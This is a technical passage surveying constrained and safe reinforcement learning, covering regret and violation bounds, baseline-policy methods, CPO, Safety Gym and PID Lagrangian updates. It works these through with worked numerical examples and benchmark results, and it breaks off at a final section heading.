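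They also compared the regularised algorithm with the ordinary one on a small random task with five states, five actions and five steps, in which actions with high rewards tended to break the constraint. The ordinary algorithm repeatedly swung over the budget throughout the run, and changing its step size altered how often it swung but not how far. The regularised algorithm's swings died down. The ordinary algorithm still looked better on the weak measures, so an experimenter who reported only those would have picked the less safe method. They chose the regularised algorithm's settings by experiment because the theorem's settings take very many episodes to show any benefit.

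### Faster rates

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, reached order √K with a Lagrange multiplier that takes only two values. It is zero if the current policy's estimated cost is within the budget and (H + 1)/ξ otherwise, where ξ is the Slater gap. Staying under budget therefore can't offset later excesses, and the larger multiplier is high enough that the reward gained by exceeding the budget never outweighs the penalty.

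For the delivery robot, applying a penalty of 20 per unit only to excess cost would have this effect. If the robot takes the short route with probability x and otherwise stays in the depot, its score is 10x up to x = 0.5 and then falls by 10 per unit of x, so the best choice is x = 0.5. To set the penalty, the designer has to know the Slater gap or a lower bound on it. The theorem also bounds only the totals over learning, so it does not show that the last policy is good.

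According to Zuo and colleagues, Kitamura and colleagues had meanwhile reduced the exponent for methods with last-iterate convergence to 6/7. Zuo and colleagues' own algorithm, FlexDOME, combines regularisation with a safety margin. In each episode it aims for a budget reduced by this margin, which lowers the agent's reward. The margin in episode k is proportional to k^(−1/6), so after a million episodes it is a tenth of its initial size. They chose this rate so that the margin shrinks no faster than the errors it has to cover, including those from regularisation. Strong violation then grows at most logarithmically with K, while strong regret grows like K^(5/6).

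| Method | Strong regret | Strong violation | Episodes needed to halve the bound on average violation | Last policy converges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Augmented Lagrangian (2023) | √K | √K | 4 times as many | Not shown |
| Regularised primal-dual (2024) | K^0.93 | K^0.93 | 16,000 times | Yes |
| Kitamura and colleagues (2024) | K^(6/7) | K^(6/7) | 128 times | Yes |
| Two-valued price (2024) | √K | √K | 4 times | Not shown |
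| FlexDOME (2026) | K^(5/6) | Nearly constant | About twice | Yes |

No method in the table combines √K regret with convergence of the last policy. Papers such as *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) continue to study this convergence.

For tasks with a single decision per episode, Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, compute the price afresh each time instead of updating the previous one. Their agent looks at the conditions, such as a drone's payload or the weather forecast, and picks one of several ready-made controllers for the whole episode. It uses the lowest price at which the estimated cost is within the budget. If the estimated cost jumps past the budget at some price, the agent mixes the choices on either side of the jump so that the cost equals the budget. With accurate estimates, the delivery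 robot would set a price of 10 and mix the short route and the depot evenly.

Strong regret and strong violation both grow like √K, apart from a factor for prediction errors. In simulations of a drone with six controllers and a building with eight thermostat schedules, strong violation was six to nine times lower with the new method than with two methods that carry the Lagrange multiplier over from past episodes. On the drone, those two methods needed about 10,000 episodes to settle, compared with 1,000 for the new method, and more than half of their violation occurred before they settled. Their regret was lower at first because they were violating the constraint.

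The method still needs an upper limit on the penalty weight, which the designer derives from the margin by which some safe policy satisfies the constraint. When Pandit and colleagues deliberately set this limit too low for the building, discomfort stayed at almost three times the budget for the whole run. They leave tasks with several decisions per episode to future work.

### How many unsafe episodes a strong bound permits

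If strong violation over K episodes is at most C·K^p, for constants C and p, then at most C·K^p/ε episodes can exceed the budget by ε or more. With C = 1, ε = 0.5 and a million episodes, an exponent of ½ allows up to 2,000 such episodes, and an exponent of 0.93 allows about 760,000, or three quarters of the total. In both cases the share of these episodes tends to zero as K grows, but their number may keep growing, and they could all come at the start.

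The constants can be very large. For a single constraint, the bound of Stradi and colleagues is of the order of H³N√(AK), where N counts the states separately for each step. A task with ten steps, ten states at each step and four actions gives 200,000·√K. Since costs are at most 1 per step, no agent can exceed its budget by more than 10 per episode, or 10K over K episodes. The bound falls below 10K only after about 400 million episodes. Until then, the theorem would hold even for an agent that incurred the maximum cost in every episode.

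A nearly constant violation has the same problem. Zuo and colleagues divide learning into two phases, because at first the safety margin may be so large that no policy can meet the reduced budget. Their proof assumes the worst possible violation throughout this early phase, whose length grows with at least the ninth power of H. For the five-step tasks in their experiments, the ninth power alone is about two million. FlexDOME stayed close to the budget in those experiments, but its margin was scaled down by a factor of 100,000, so the results do not test the margin in the theorem.

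The designer can also tighten the budget slightly so that most episodes meet the original budget rather than exceed it by up to ε. Müller and colleagues suggest a reduction of order K^((p−1)/2). Ignoring constants, the reduction after a million episodes is about 0.03 if p = ½, but about 0.6 if p = 0.93, which is more than the delivery robot's entire budget.

An agent that starts with no knowledge of costs or transitions cannot avoid some early violations. To prevent them, the designer has to supply extra information, such as a policy that already meets the budget.

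## Keeping the constraint in every episode of learning

Some algorithms keep expected cost within the budget from the first episode of learning to the last. Researchers call this zero violation, and it means that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J_c(πₖ) ≤ d for every episode k from 1 to K

Strong violation is then also zero. The guarantee applies to policies and does not rule out accidents. The delivery robot's policy of tossing a coin to choose between the short route and the depot meets the guarantee in every episode, even those in which the robot collides with something.

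The algorithm computes confidence sets, which are ranges for the unknown costs and transition probabilities. The probability that these ranges contain the true values throughout learning is 1 − δ, which is different from the probability of avoiding an accident. Every policy the agent runs meets the budget as long as the ranges contain the true values. Otherwise the theorems don't apply, and the agent could exceed the budget in every episode.

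### A policy known to be safe

To make zero violation possible, the designer supplies a safe baseline policy whose expected cost is at most d − ξ. For the delivery robot, the baseline can be staying in the depot, which gives ξ = 0.5. For a self-driving car, *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a rule-based controller that puts avoiding collisions first and keeps to strict speed limits.

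A robot that always stays in the depot learns nothing about the routes. But the baseline leaves part of the budget unused, so the robot can use the rest to try policies whose cost it does not yet know.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with a task that has one decision per episode. A list of m numbers, called features, describes each option. The expected reward and the expected cost are weighted sums of these features, and the agent has to learn the weights from noisy observations. The features of a delivery route might be its length and the number of pedestrians. Because the same weights apply to every route, a trip on one also gives information about the others.

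Let β(π) measure the agent's uncertainty about a policy π. If every option has its own feature, an option that the agent has tried n times has uncertainty 1/√(n + 1). The uncertainty of a randomised policy is the average of its options' uncertainties, weighted by their probabilities. With high probability, the estimated cost of every policy π is within Cβ(π) of its true cost, where the constant C depends on the noise, m and the logarithm of K.

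Before each episode, the agent checks whether it is sure enough about the baseline. If Cβ(baseline) is more than ξ/2, it plays the baseline. Otherwise it looks at all policies whose pessimistic cost is within the budget:

estimated cost + Cβ(π) ≤ d

Among these, it plays the one with the highest optimistic reward:

estimated reward + C(1 + 2B/ξ) β(π)

where B is an upper limit on rewards. The true cost of a policy is at most its pessimistic cost, so every policy that the agent plays is safe as long as the confidence sets hold.

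Suppose the delivery robot can choose only between the depot and the short route, and C is 5. The robot first stays in the depot for 399 episodes, until 5/√(n + 1), and therefore the depot's pessimistic cost, has fallen to 0.25. The robot has never tried the short route, so the route's estimated cost is still the starting value of 0 and its pessimistic cost is 5. If the robot takes the short route with probability x, the overall pessimistic cost is 0.25(1 − x) + 5x, which stays within 0.5 as long as x is at most about 5 per cent. The uncertainty bonus makes the untried route appear to be worth 205, although no reward exceeds 10, so the robot uses the full 5 per cent. The permitted share grows as the robot collects data. If the estimates are close to the true costs, the share grows roughly as follows.

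| Episodes so far | Trips on the short route | Pessimistic cost, depot | Pessimistic cost, short route | Largest permitted share of short route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 399 | 0 | 0.25 | 5 | 5% |
| 950 | 99 | 0.17 | 1.49 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 3,600 | 0.06 | 1.08 | 43% |

The share approaches the optimal 50 per cent from below and never exceeds it.

The theorem requires a constant much larger than 5. For costs between 0 and 20, a million episodes and δ = 0.01, C comes to about 73, and the robot has to stay in the depot for about 85,000 episodes before its first trip.

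### Why the method works

If the agent planned for a billion episodes instead of a million, the wait in the depot would rise only from 85,000 to about 110,000 episodes. Each baseline episode reduces the uncertainty that made it necessary. When options have separate features, the squared uncertainties at successive plays of one option are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and over K plays they add up to only about ln K. When options share features, the sum over all episodes is at most of the order of m ln K. Every episode in which the agent falls back on the baseline adds at least (ξ/2C)² to this sum, so the number of such episodes is at most of the order of

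m (2C/ξ)² ln K

Once the agent is sure enough of the baseline, it also needs other policies that pass the pessimistic test. Consider a mixture that plays the best permitted policy with probability α and the baseline otherwise. Its true expected cost is at least (1 − α)ξ below the budget. The estimate of its cost may be too high by Cβ(mixture), and the pessimistic test adds the same amount again, so the mixture is certain to pass if

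2Cβ(mixture) ≤ (1 − α)ξ

At α = 0 the mixture is the baseline, which satisfies this condition because the agent has already checked that Cβ(baseline) is at most ξ/2. As the agent learns more about the best policy, larger values of α also satisfy it.

The usual regret analysis relies on the agent choosing a policy whose score is at least the true reward of the best permitted policy. The pessimistic test complicates this because the best policy may fail it, and the mixture that passes earns less. If rewards lie between 0 and B, the mixture loses at most (1 − α)B. At the largest α that satisfies the condition, the mixture's uncertainty is exactly (1 − α)ξ/2C, so a bonus of 2BC/ξ per unit of uncertainty adds (1 − α)B to its score and offsets the whole loss. The agent never computes this mixture. It picks the highest-scoring policy among all those that pass, so its choice also scores at least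 the reward of the best permitted policy.

An episode's regret is then at most a constant multiple of the bonus. The uncertainties of the policies that the agent plays add up to the order of √(mK), and the bonus contains a factor of 1/ξ. Up to logarithms, Kitamura and colleagues obtain a regret of order

m²/ξ² + √(m³K)/ξ

The first term covers the baseline episodes and the second covers all the others.

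### Tasks with many steps

Combining an optimistic reward with a pessimistic cost is an older idea. In 2021, Liu and colleagues proposed OptPess-LP for tasks small enough to count visits to every state. It solves a linear program with both adjustments before each episode. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) uses both adjustments and also assumes the most favourable transition probabilities that the data still allow.

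A favourable model can underestimate the cost of a risky policy, so DOPE adds two terms to the estimated cost of each action. The first covers the possible error in the cost estimate. The second is H times the possible error in the transition probabilities, because a single wrong prediction can change the cost of the remaining steps by up to H. Bura and colleagues proved that these terms cover the difference between the favourable model and the true one, so with high probability every policy DOPE chooses stays within the budget.

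DOPE's regret bound is of order SH³√(AK)/ξ, which is smaller than the bound for OptPess-LP by a factor of √S. DOPE first plays the baseline for a fixed number of episodes, of order S²AH⁴/ξ². With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a margin of 1, this comes to 4 million episodes before constants and logarithms are included.

DOPE and OptPess-LP behaved very differently in simulation. In one task, a wireless base station sends media to a device and has to keep the device's buffer from running empty, but may use its fast service in only half of the ten steps on average. The baseline used only a fifth of that budget. Both algorithms stayed within the limit. DOPE's regret soon grew only in proportion to √K, while OptPess-LP was so pessimistic that it kept returning to the baseline, and its regret kept growing linearly. OptCMDP, Efroni and colleagues' algorithm that re-solves a linear program before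 each episode, learned faster than either but substantially exceeded the limit.

Linear programs become impractical as the number of states grows. For a test task with 100 states, 3 actions and 4 steps, DOPE's program would need matrices with at least ten billion entries. Kitamura and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm for linear CMDPs, in which known features of a state and action determine the transition probabilities, again through unknown weights. The computation depends on the number of features rather than the number of states, so the number of states can be very large.

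The algorithm gives each action a score, which is the sum of its optimistic reward, a bonus to compensate for pessimism, and λ times its pessimistic safety value. The policy favours actions with high scores. A larger λ makes the policy safer, so before each episode the algorithm repeatedly halves the range of candidates to find the smallest λ whose policy passes the pessimistic test. If even the largest λ fails, the agent plays the baseline. The primal-dual methods, by contrast, raise the multiplier only after an unsafe episode.

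This was the first algorithm for linear CMDPs with both zero violation and regret of order √K. Its search works for only one constraint, because with several, λ is a list of numbers and cannot be found by halving a range. The proof also requires every episode to start in the same state. In three simulated environments, over ten random seeds, the agent never exceeded the limit and stopped using the baseline after about 10,000 episodes. These results support the method but not the constants in the theorem, because Kitamura and colleagues used small bonuses that they chose by hand.

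### The price of a narrow margin

For all these algorithms, the regret bound has one term of order √K/ξ and another of order 1/ξ². Halving the margin ξ doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

Some of this added regret is unavoidable. According to Kitamura and colleagues, Pacchiano and colleagues proved in 2021 that even with one decision per episode, regret must be at least of the order of √(AK) or 1/ξ², whichever is larger. This lower bound does not multiply √K by 1/ξ, although the regret bound of every known algorithm with zero violation does. Nobody knows whether a better algorithm could remove that factor or whether zero violation makes it necessary. At a margin ξ of 0.01, removing it would lower the bound on long-run regret by a factor of 100.

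The bounds are smaller for a baseline that stays far below the budget, but such a baseline usually earns little. The delivery robot could also start from a policy that takes the short route in 40 per cent of episodes. This earns 4 per episode instead of 0, but it reduces the margin from 0.5 to 0.1 and makes the bound on the number of baseline episodes 25 times as large. When Bura and colleagues compared baselines in simulation, the less cautious ones led to modestly lower regret, probably because they lost less reward in each episode the agent spent on them.

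### Learning without a baseline

Li and colleagues study agents with several rewards to balance, such as speed and energy use, but their results on safety also apply to a single reward. Before each episode, their algorithm chooses a new policy and computes U, the highest expected cost that the data allow for it. If U is over the budget, the agent tosses a weighted coin and plays the baseline, whose expected cost is c_b, with probability

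(U − d)/(U − c_b)

Otherwise it follows the new policy for the whole episode. The expected cost over both outcomes of the coin toss is then at most d.

This rule lets the agent explore from the first episode. Suppose an episode has ten steps with a cost of at most 1 each, the budget is 2 and the baseline costs 1. In the first episode, the agent plays the baseline with probability 8/9 and picks every action at random with probability 1/9. The random policy could cost 10, but the average cost across the two policies is at most 2, so the episode is safe under the theorem. The delivery robot's mixture of depot and short route is safe in the same sense. A designer who wants the agent never to follow an untested policy for a whole episode would not accept either mixture.

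The guarantee weakens as the designer knows less. If the designer knows a safe baseline but not its cost, the agent first plays the baseline until its average cost is reliably below the budget. With ten steps per episode, a margin of 1, a million episodes and δ = 0.01, this takes at most about 16,000 episodes, and violation remains zero.

If a safe policy exists but nobody knows one, the agent must search for it and will probably exceed the budget while searching. In this first phase, one learning algorithm chooses policies to reduce cost, and another puts more weight on whichever constraint is most at risk of being violated. The phase ends when the policies so far have, on average, stayed far enough below the budget. From then on, the agent uses a random draw from these policies as its baseline, and every later episode is safe in expectation. A single draw may still pick an early policy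 that exceeds the budget.

Total violation therefore stays constant once the phase is over, but it isn't zero. Li and colleagues bound it by H times the length of the phase. The phase lasts on the order of (H⁴S²A + nH²)/ξ² episodes, where n is the number of constraints and ξ is the largest margin that any policy achieves. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, one constraint and a margin of 1, the phase may last about 4 million episodes, and the bound on total violation is about 40 million. The bound assumes the worst possible excess in every episode of the phase, so actual violation may be far lower.

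Their algorithms also have a weaker guarantee when the margin ξ is small. The bound on how far the final policy falls short of the best one is proportional to 1/ξ², compared with 1/ξ for the single-reward algorithms.

### A barrier at the limit

The methods so far rely on confidence sets for costs or transitions. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A Safe Exploration Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use policy gradients instead and need neither a model of the environment nor a simulator. Their method, LB-SGD, adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective. In its simplest form, the agent maximises

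J(π) + η log( d − J_c(π) )

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the expected cost approaches the budget, so an agent that starts with a safe policy and takes small enough steps keeps its expected cost within the budget. For the delivery robot, the best probability of taking the short route is 0.5 − η/10, which is 0.4 at η = 1 and 0.49 at η = 0.1. A smaller η brings the policy closer to the optimum, but it also brings the expected cost closer to the budget, where the barrier is steep and an error in the estimated gradient is more dangerous.

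Ni and Kamgarpour proved that the policy stays within the budget throughout learning and comes within ε of the best reward after on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples. The best comparable method, which meets the budget only once it has converged, needs on the order of 1/ε⁴. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of samples by 64 for the barrier method, compared with 16 for the other. The proof assumes, roughly, that every change in the policy's parameters affects its behaviour and that the policy class can represent good policies with limited error.

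### Handing over to a cautious policy

An agent can also reconsider its choice in the middle of an episode. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduced SOOPER, an algorithm for robots with continuous states and actions. The designer supplies a cautious policy, called the prior policy, which may come from a simulator or recorded data. At each step, the agent adds the cost already incurred in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking its next action and then following the prior policy. If the sum is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it follows the prior policy.

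Suppose the budget is 10, a car has incurred a cost of 6, and the estimated cost of taking its next action and then following the prior policy is 3. The total is 9, so the car takes the action. A few steps later it has incurred 7 and the estimate is 3.5, for a total of 10.5, so the prior policy takes over. The agent chooses its own actions only while the prior policy could still finish the episode within the budget in expectation, so it always has a safe way to continue.

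The safety theorem, like the others, limits expected discounted cost, and it holds for every episode of learning with probability at least 1 − δ. The check uses the actual cost so far, so the agent becomes more cautious in an episode that has gone badly. But the estimate of the remaining cost is an average, so a single episode may still exceed the budget.

The theorem assumes that the random disturbances to the motion are Gaussian. It also assumes that the dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly, and that the designer knows upper limits on their rates of change and on the complexity of the dynamics. The agent's uncertainty about its model must be large enough to cover the model's real errors, and the prior policy must meet the budget in every environment the designer initially considers possible. If the real robot differs from the simulator by more than the designer allowed for, the prior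 policy may be unsafe.

The pessimistic estimate adds a penalty to the cost wherever the agent's model is uncertain, and the penalty in the theorem is very large. It includes the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 for a discount factor of 0.99, and it grows as the random disturbances become smaller. In an unfamiliar area, a car that followed the theorem exactly would switch to the prior policy almost immediately.

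The agent trains in its learned model to improve on the prior policy. A simulated episode ends wherever the prior policy would take over in reality, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would still collect. It therefore learns to avoid a handover whenever it can collect more reward by acting safely itself. It also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states and actions. The data it gathers there shrink the pessimistic penalty, so it can act without a handover more often.

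Earlier methods separated exploration from the pursuit of reward. ActSafe (As and colleagues, 2025) first explores safely without regard to reward, then looks for a good policy. Its guarantee about reward applies to the final policy, and the agent may earn very little while it explores. Wendl and colleagues also proved that SOOPER's regret over all N episodes is at most of order Γ^(7/2)·√N, where Γ measures how much N log N observations can reveal about the dynamics. Γ grows slowly if the dynamics are very smooth, but if it grows as fast as N^(1/7), the bound grows in proportion to N and no longer implies that the agent approaches the best policy.

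Wendl and colleagues tested a version that replaces the theoretical model with a group of neural networks and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The theorem doesn't cover this version, because nobody can confirm that the disagreement is always large enough. On five simulated tasks, they trained the prior policy with altered dynamics and then let each algorithm continue learning with the true ones. SOOPER kept its average cost within the budget throughout training on all five tasks. It also matched or exceeded the reward of every competing algorithm that did so. By default, the averages came from batches of 128 runs, so individual runs may have gone over budget.

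SOOPER also stayed within the budget on a task where the agent sees only three 64 × 64 greyscale frames at a time. In another test, the prior policy came from two million recorded steps of a navigation task rather than from a simulator. SOOPER again met the constraint and earned more reward than the competing algorithms.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The controller acted 60 times per second, with delays in the motors and the position measurements. The car started with a prior policy from a physics simulator and continued learning on the real track. In five repetitions, it met the constraint throughout learning and ended with roughly twice the reward of the prior policy.

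## What deep reinforcement learning algorithms do during training

Unlike SOOPER, which starts from a policy that the designer already trusts, most deep reinforcement learning starts from a neural network with random weights, in tasks with too many states to list. The usual algorithms estimate the policy's cost from a batch of recent episodes, adjust the network a little, and repeat this thousands of times. Some come with a theorem about each adjustment, but the programs that researchers run differ from the algorithms that the theorems cover.

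### The trust-region step

The best-known theorem of this kind is due to Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. Their algorithm, CPO, uses advantages. The advantage Aₖ(s, a) is the extra reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy πₖ, compared with following πₖ from the start. The cost advantage Cₖ(s, a) is the same quantity for cost. At each update, CPO looks for the policy π that maximises

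E[ Aₖ(s, a) ]

subject to two conditions:

J_c(πₖ) + E[ Cₖ(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

average KL divergence between π and πₖ ≤ δ

In both expectations, the states come from episodes of the current policy and the actions from the candidate π. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The trust region is the set of policies within distance δ of the current one. At δ = 0.01, the probability of any group of actions can change by at most about 7 percentage points, averaged over the states the current policy visits.

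The left side of the first condition predicts the candidate's expected cost. It assumes that the candidate visits the same states as the current policy, as if the agent went back to its old behaviour after each changed action. A car that steers slightly too far to the right once may stay on the road, while a car that does so at every step ends up in a ditch. Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on this error:

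J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest magnitude of the new policy's expected cost advantage in any state. The bound adds the permitted excess to the budget d rather than to the previous policy's cost, so the excess does not accumulate across updates.

With the typical settings δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, however, the permitted excess is 1,400ε. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so once ε is above about 0.07 the theorem places no further limit on it. At ε = 0.1, reducing the permitted excess to 1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller, unless ε also shrank with the step.

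Achiam and colleagues also derived a stricter update, which adds a penalty to the predicted cost for every move away from the current policy. If the first policy is within budget, all later ones are too. They didn't use this version because the penalty is so steep when γ is close to 1 that the agent would hardly learn.

### What the practical version gives up

CPO can't solve its update exactly for a network with thousands of parameters, so it uses linear approximations of the reward and cost conditions and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence, all estimated from a batch of episodes. It then shortens the step until the estimated cost is within the limit. If the batch contains fewer accidents than the policy causes on average, the estimate is too low and the true cost may exceed the limit.

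After a bad step, there may be no policy in the trust region that satisfies the approximate constraint. CPO then ignores reward for one update and moves in the direction that lowers cost fastest. The bound assumes an exact solution computed with exact expectations, so it doesn't cover the ordinary steps of the practical version or these recovery steps. To compensate, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin to the cost, based on a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. In their tests this margin almost completely made up for the approximation errors, but there is no theorem for how large it has to be.

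"Constrained Policy Optimization" reports tests of CPO on simulated robots that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower area, and on robots that collected apples while avoiding bombs. It compares CPO with a primal-dual method that used the same trust-region updates. CPO brought the cost almost straight to the limit and kept it close. The primal-dual method usually ended within the limit but sometimes far exceeded it during training. In one task, the four-legged robot trained with the primal-dual method stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th update. The cost then rose faster than the Lagrange multiplier could adjust. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest robot but could greatly reduce its reward.

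Later methods reuse the same step for other constraints. *TRC* (2023) applies it to AVaR, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) to VaR.

### Safety Gym and the return of the multiplier

Two years later, in 2019, Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, released Safety Gym, a benchmark on which CPO did badly. Its 18 test environments combine three robots (a point-like one, a car and a four-legged one with 12 joints), three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing the right button and pushing a box) and two levels of difficulty. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe route. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost budget is 25. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the robot may touch things it should avoid in up to 2.5 per cent of steps.

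Ray and colleagues compared CPO with TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag, the Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms. TRPO uses the same trust region as CPO but has no cost constraint. PPO has a similar effect with less computation, because it gives the policy no credit for changing an action's probability by more than a set percentage. The Lagrangian versions adjust the multiplier after each batch. Ray and colleagues were surprised that CPO performed poorly compared with these simpler methods, which don't bound how far a single update can exceed the cost limit. CPO's approximations probably matter more in Safety Gym than in the easier tasks used to test it in 2017.

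Ray and colleagues measure safety during training by the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of training steps. It covers everything the agent did while learning, whereas separate test episodes show only what it has learned. The budget of 25 corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025, so even an agent that met it exactly from the first episode would take 250,000 unsafe steps in a training run of ten million.

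### Damping the multiplier

Lagrangian methods overshoot and oscillate because the multiplier reacts to the sum of past violations. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as integral control, which engineers use in thermostats and cruise control and know to be prone to oscillation. They added the two terms that engineers usually combine with it:

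λ = max( 0, K_P (J_c − d) + K_I · I + K_D · max(0, J_c − previous J_c) )

The algorithm keeps I, the running sum of J_c − d, at or above zero. The K_P term responds to the current violation, and the K_D term responds to a rise in cost even when the cost is under budget.

Suppose the budget is 25, the cost has just reached 45, and the running sum is 120. With K_I = 0.01 alone, the multiplier is 1.2. Adding K_P = 1 raises it to 21.2. Stooke and colleagues rescale each update to give the cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ) and the reward the rest, so adding K_P raises the weight on cost from 55 to 95 per cent. When the cost returns to 25, the extra 20 disappears at once, while the running sum takes many updates to shrink.

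In Safety Gym, the K_P term damped the oscillations for the four-legged robot at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Stooke and colleagues measured safety by the strong violation, the sum of excess cost over all updates. The K_P term lowered this total for nearly every value of K_I in four environments, with four runs per setting. A large K_I alone also stopped the oscillations, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. The K_D term removed overshoot and slowed the approach to the cost limit. These results are experimental, and Stooke and colleagues left a rigorous analysis of the new terms to later work.

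### Checking actions before the agent takes them

A multiplier corrects the policy only after a batch of episodes, whereas a safety critic can block a single action. The critic is a network that predicts the cost or the chance of an accident that will follow from an action, and the agent discards proposed actions for which the prediction is too high. A recovery policy takes over when the predicted risk is high and steers the agent back to safety, much as the prior policy does in SOOPER.

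A critic trained from scratch, like the agent it protects, needs examples of danger before it can recognise any. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) discuss critics and learned resets of this sort. They conclude that an agent without a model of its environment will almost certainly visit unsafe regions, and that the realistic aim is to reduce the number of violations.

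Simmer begins with a strict budget and relaxes it, because bursts of cost during training were usually smaller when the budget was lower. An agent with a final budget of 25 might start at 5. After each round of training, the algorithm raises the budget if the cost was well below it and lowers it if the cost was well above, but never sets it higher than 25. As in Sauté RL, the agent also receives its remaining budget as an input. This matters when two safe routes cross, since an agent that has used most of its budget on the first half of one route may not have enough left for the second half of the other.

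### Practising in a learned model

Algorithms can also reduce harm by needing fewer real steps to learn. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) acknowledges that algorithms such as PPO-Lag and CPO, which learn only from the current policy's episodes, use data inefficiently, but defends them as clear and strong baselines. An agent can learn more from each real step by using a world model, a network that learns to predict the agent's observations, rewards and damage, so that the agent can practise on predicted episodes.

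SafeDreamer, from Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), has versions that use the model differently. One plans at every step by generating many sequences of actions and predicting their reward and cost. If enough sequences have a predicted cost within the limit, it favours those with the highest predicted reward among them. Otherwise it favours the sequences with the lowest predicted cost. It refines the sequences over several rounds before the robot moves. Because this planning takes time, another version trains an ordinary policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps, with a Lagrange multiplier on the predicted cost.

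Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on five navigation tasks in which the robot saw only camera images, with five runs per experiment. After two million training steps, the version with the trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, and incurred 94.3 per cent less cost. The claim of nearly zero cost refers to final performance. The robot starts every episode in a safe place and could avoid all cost by standing still, so the low cost is meaningful only because the reward was also high.

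Collisions inside the model are harmless, but the model learns to predict them from real collisions. Huang and colleagues found that SafeDreamer's ability to reduce cost depended heavily on how well the model was built and trained, and they suggest that the reduction comes from accurate predictions of safety-related states. They also report safe behaviour from early in training but do not prove a bound on the cost incurred during training.

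### Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym depended on software that was no longer maintained. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) replaced it with *Safety-Gymnasium*, which has more robots and tasks, and published a library of 16 algorithms with it. They trained and tested the single-robot algorithms on 20 navigation tasks, again with a budget of 25. The averages over those tasks follow, with cost as a multiple of the budget and reward as a multiple of ordinary PPO's reward.

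| Algorithm | Tasks over budget | Average cost | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, no constraint | 20 of 20 | 7.9 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lag | 6 of 20 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 11 of 20 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| TRPO-Lag | 12 of 20 | 1.23 | 0.64 |
| CPO | 12 of 20 | 1.32 | 0.67 |

PPO-Lag was the safest, partly because it often did very little. On seven of the tasks, its reward was less than a tenth of PPO's. All the constrained algorithms had much lower costs than PPO, but none stayed within the cost budget on every task, even after training.

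Implementations of the same algorithm differ at least as much as the algorithms themselves do. Ji and colleagues compared their library with older ones. On one task with a car, CPO's cost was 1.75 times the budget in their library and 3.65 and 3.30 times the budget in two others. On a simple goal task, PPO-Lag exceeded the budget by half in their library but stayed 23 per cent below it in OpenAI's. The ranking in the table may therefore depend as much on the code as on the methods.

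The algorithms did better on six tasks in which a robot has to run without going too fast. Every constrained algorithm was within budget on average across those tasks, although TRPO-Lag reached 2.4 times the budget on the humanoid robot. Ji and colleagues link the larger swings in the navigation tasks to the greater randomness of those tasks.

### Newer updates

Recent work has returned to limiting each update. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey observe in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that policy optimisation is often unstable near the constraint limit, where the best policies usually lie.

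*Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) changes how the algorithm measures distance between policies, so that the trust region contains only safe ones. In theory, the constraint then holds throughout training. In experiments, the method reduced violations but did not eliminate them, and its reward was competitive. An algorithm that estimates cost from samples can't determine exactly which policies are safe.

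SB-TRPO, which aims for a cost of zero, requires every update to achieve a set share of the largest available reduction in estimated cost. If the best available step would lower the estimated cost by 10 and the share is 60 per cent, the algorithm looks for a step that lowers it by about 6 while raising reward. This avoids updates that only lower cost, which CPO makes when it recovers from a constraint violation.

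In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) likewise make the policy safer gradually instead of forcing it into the safe set at once. At each update, they first solve a simpler problem that isn't tied to a neural network and whose solution is guaranteed to move closer to the set of safe policies. They then train the network to imitate that solution. They report more stable training, especially early on, before the agent has learned the limits, and results at least comparable to those of carefully tuned competitors.

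The theorem guarantees that the policy converges to the safe set, but the policy may violate the constraint before it gets there. If each update halved the excess, a policy that was 40 over budget would still be 5 over after three updates. The network may also imitate the safe solution imperfectly.

### How the measure decides the verdict

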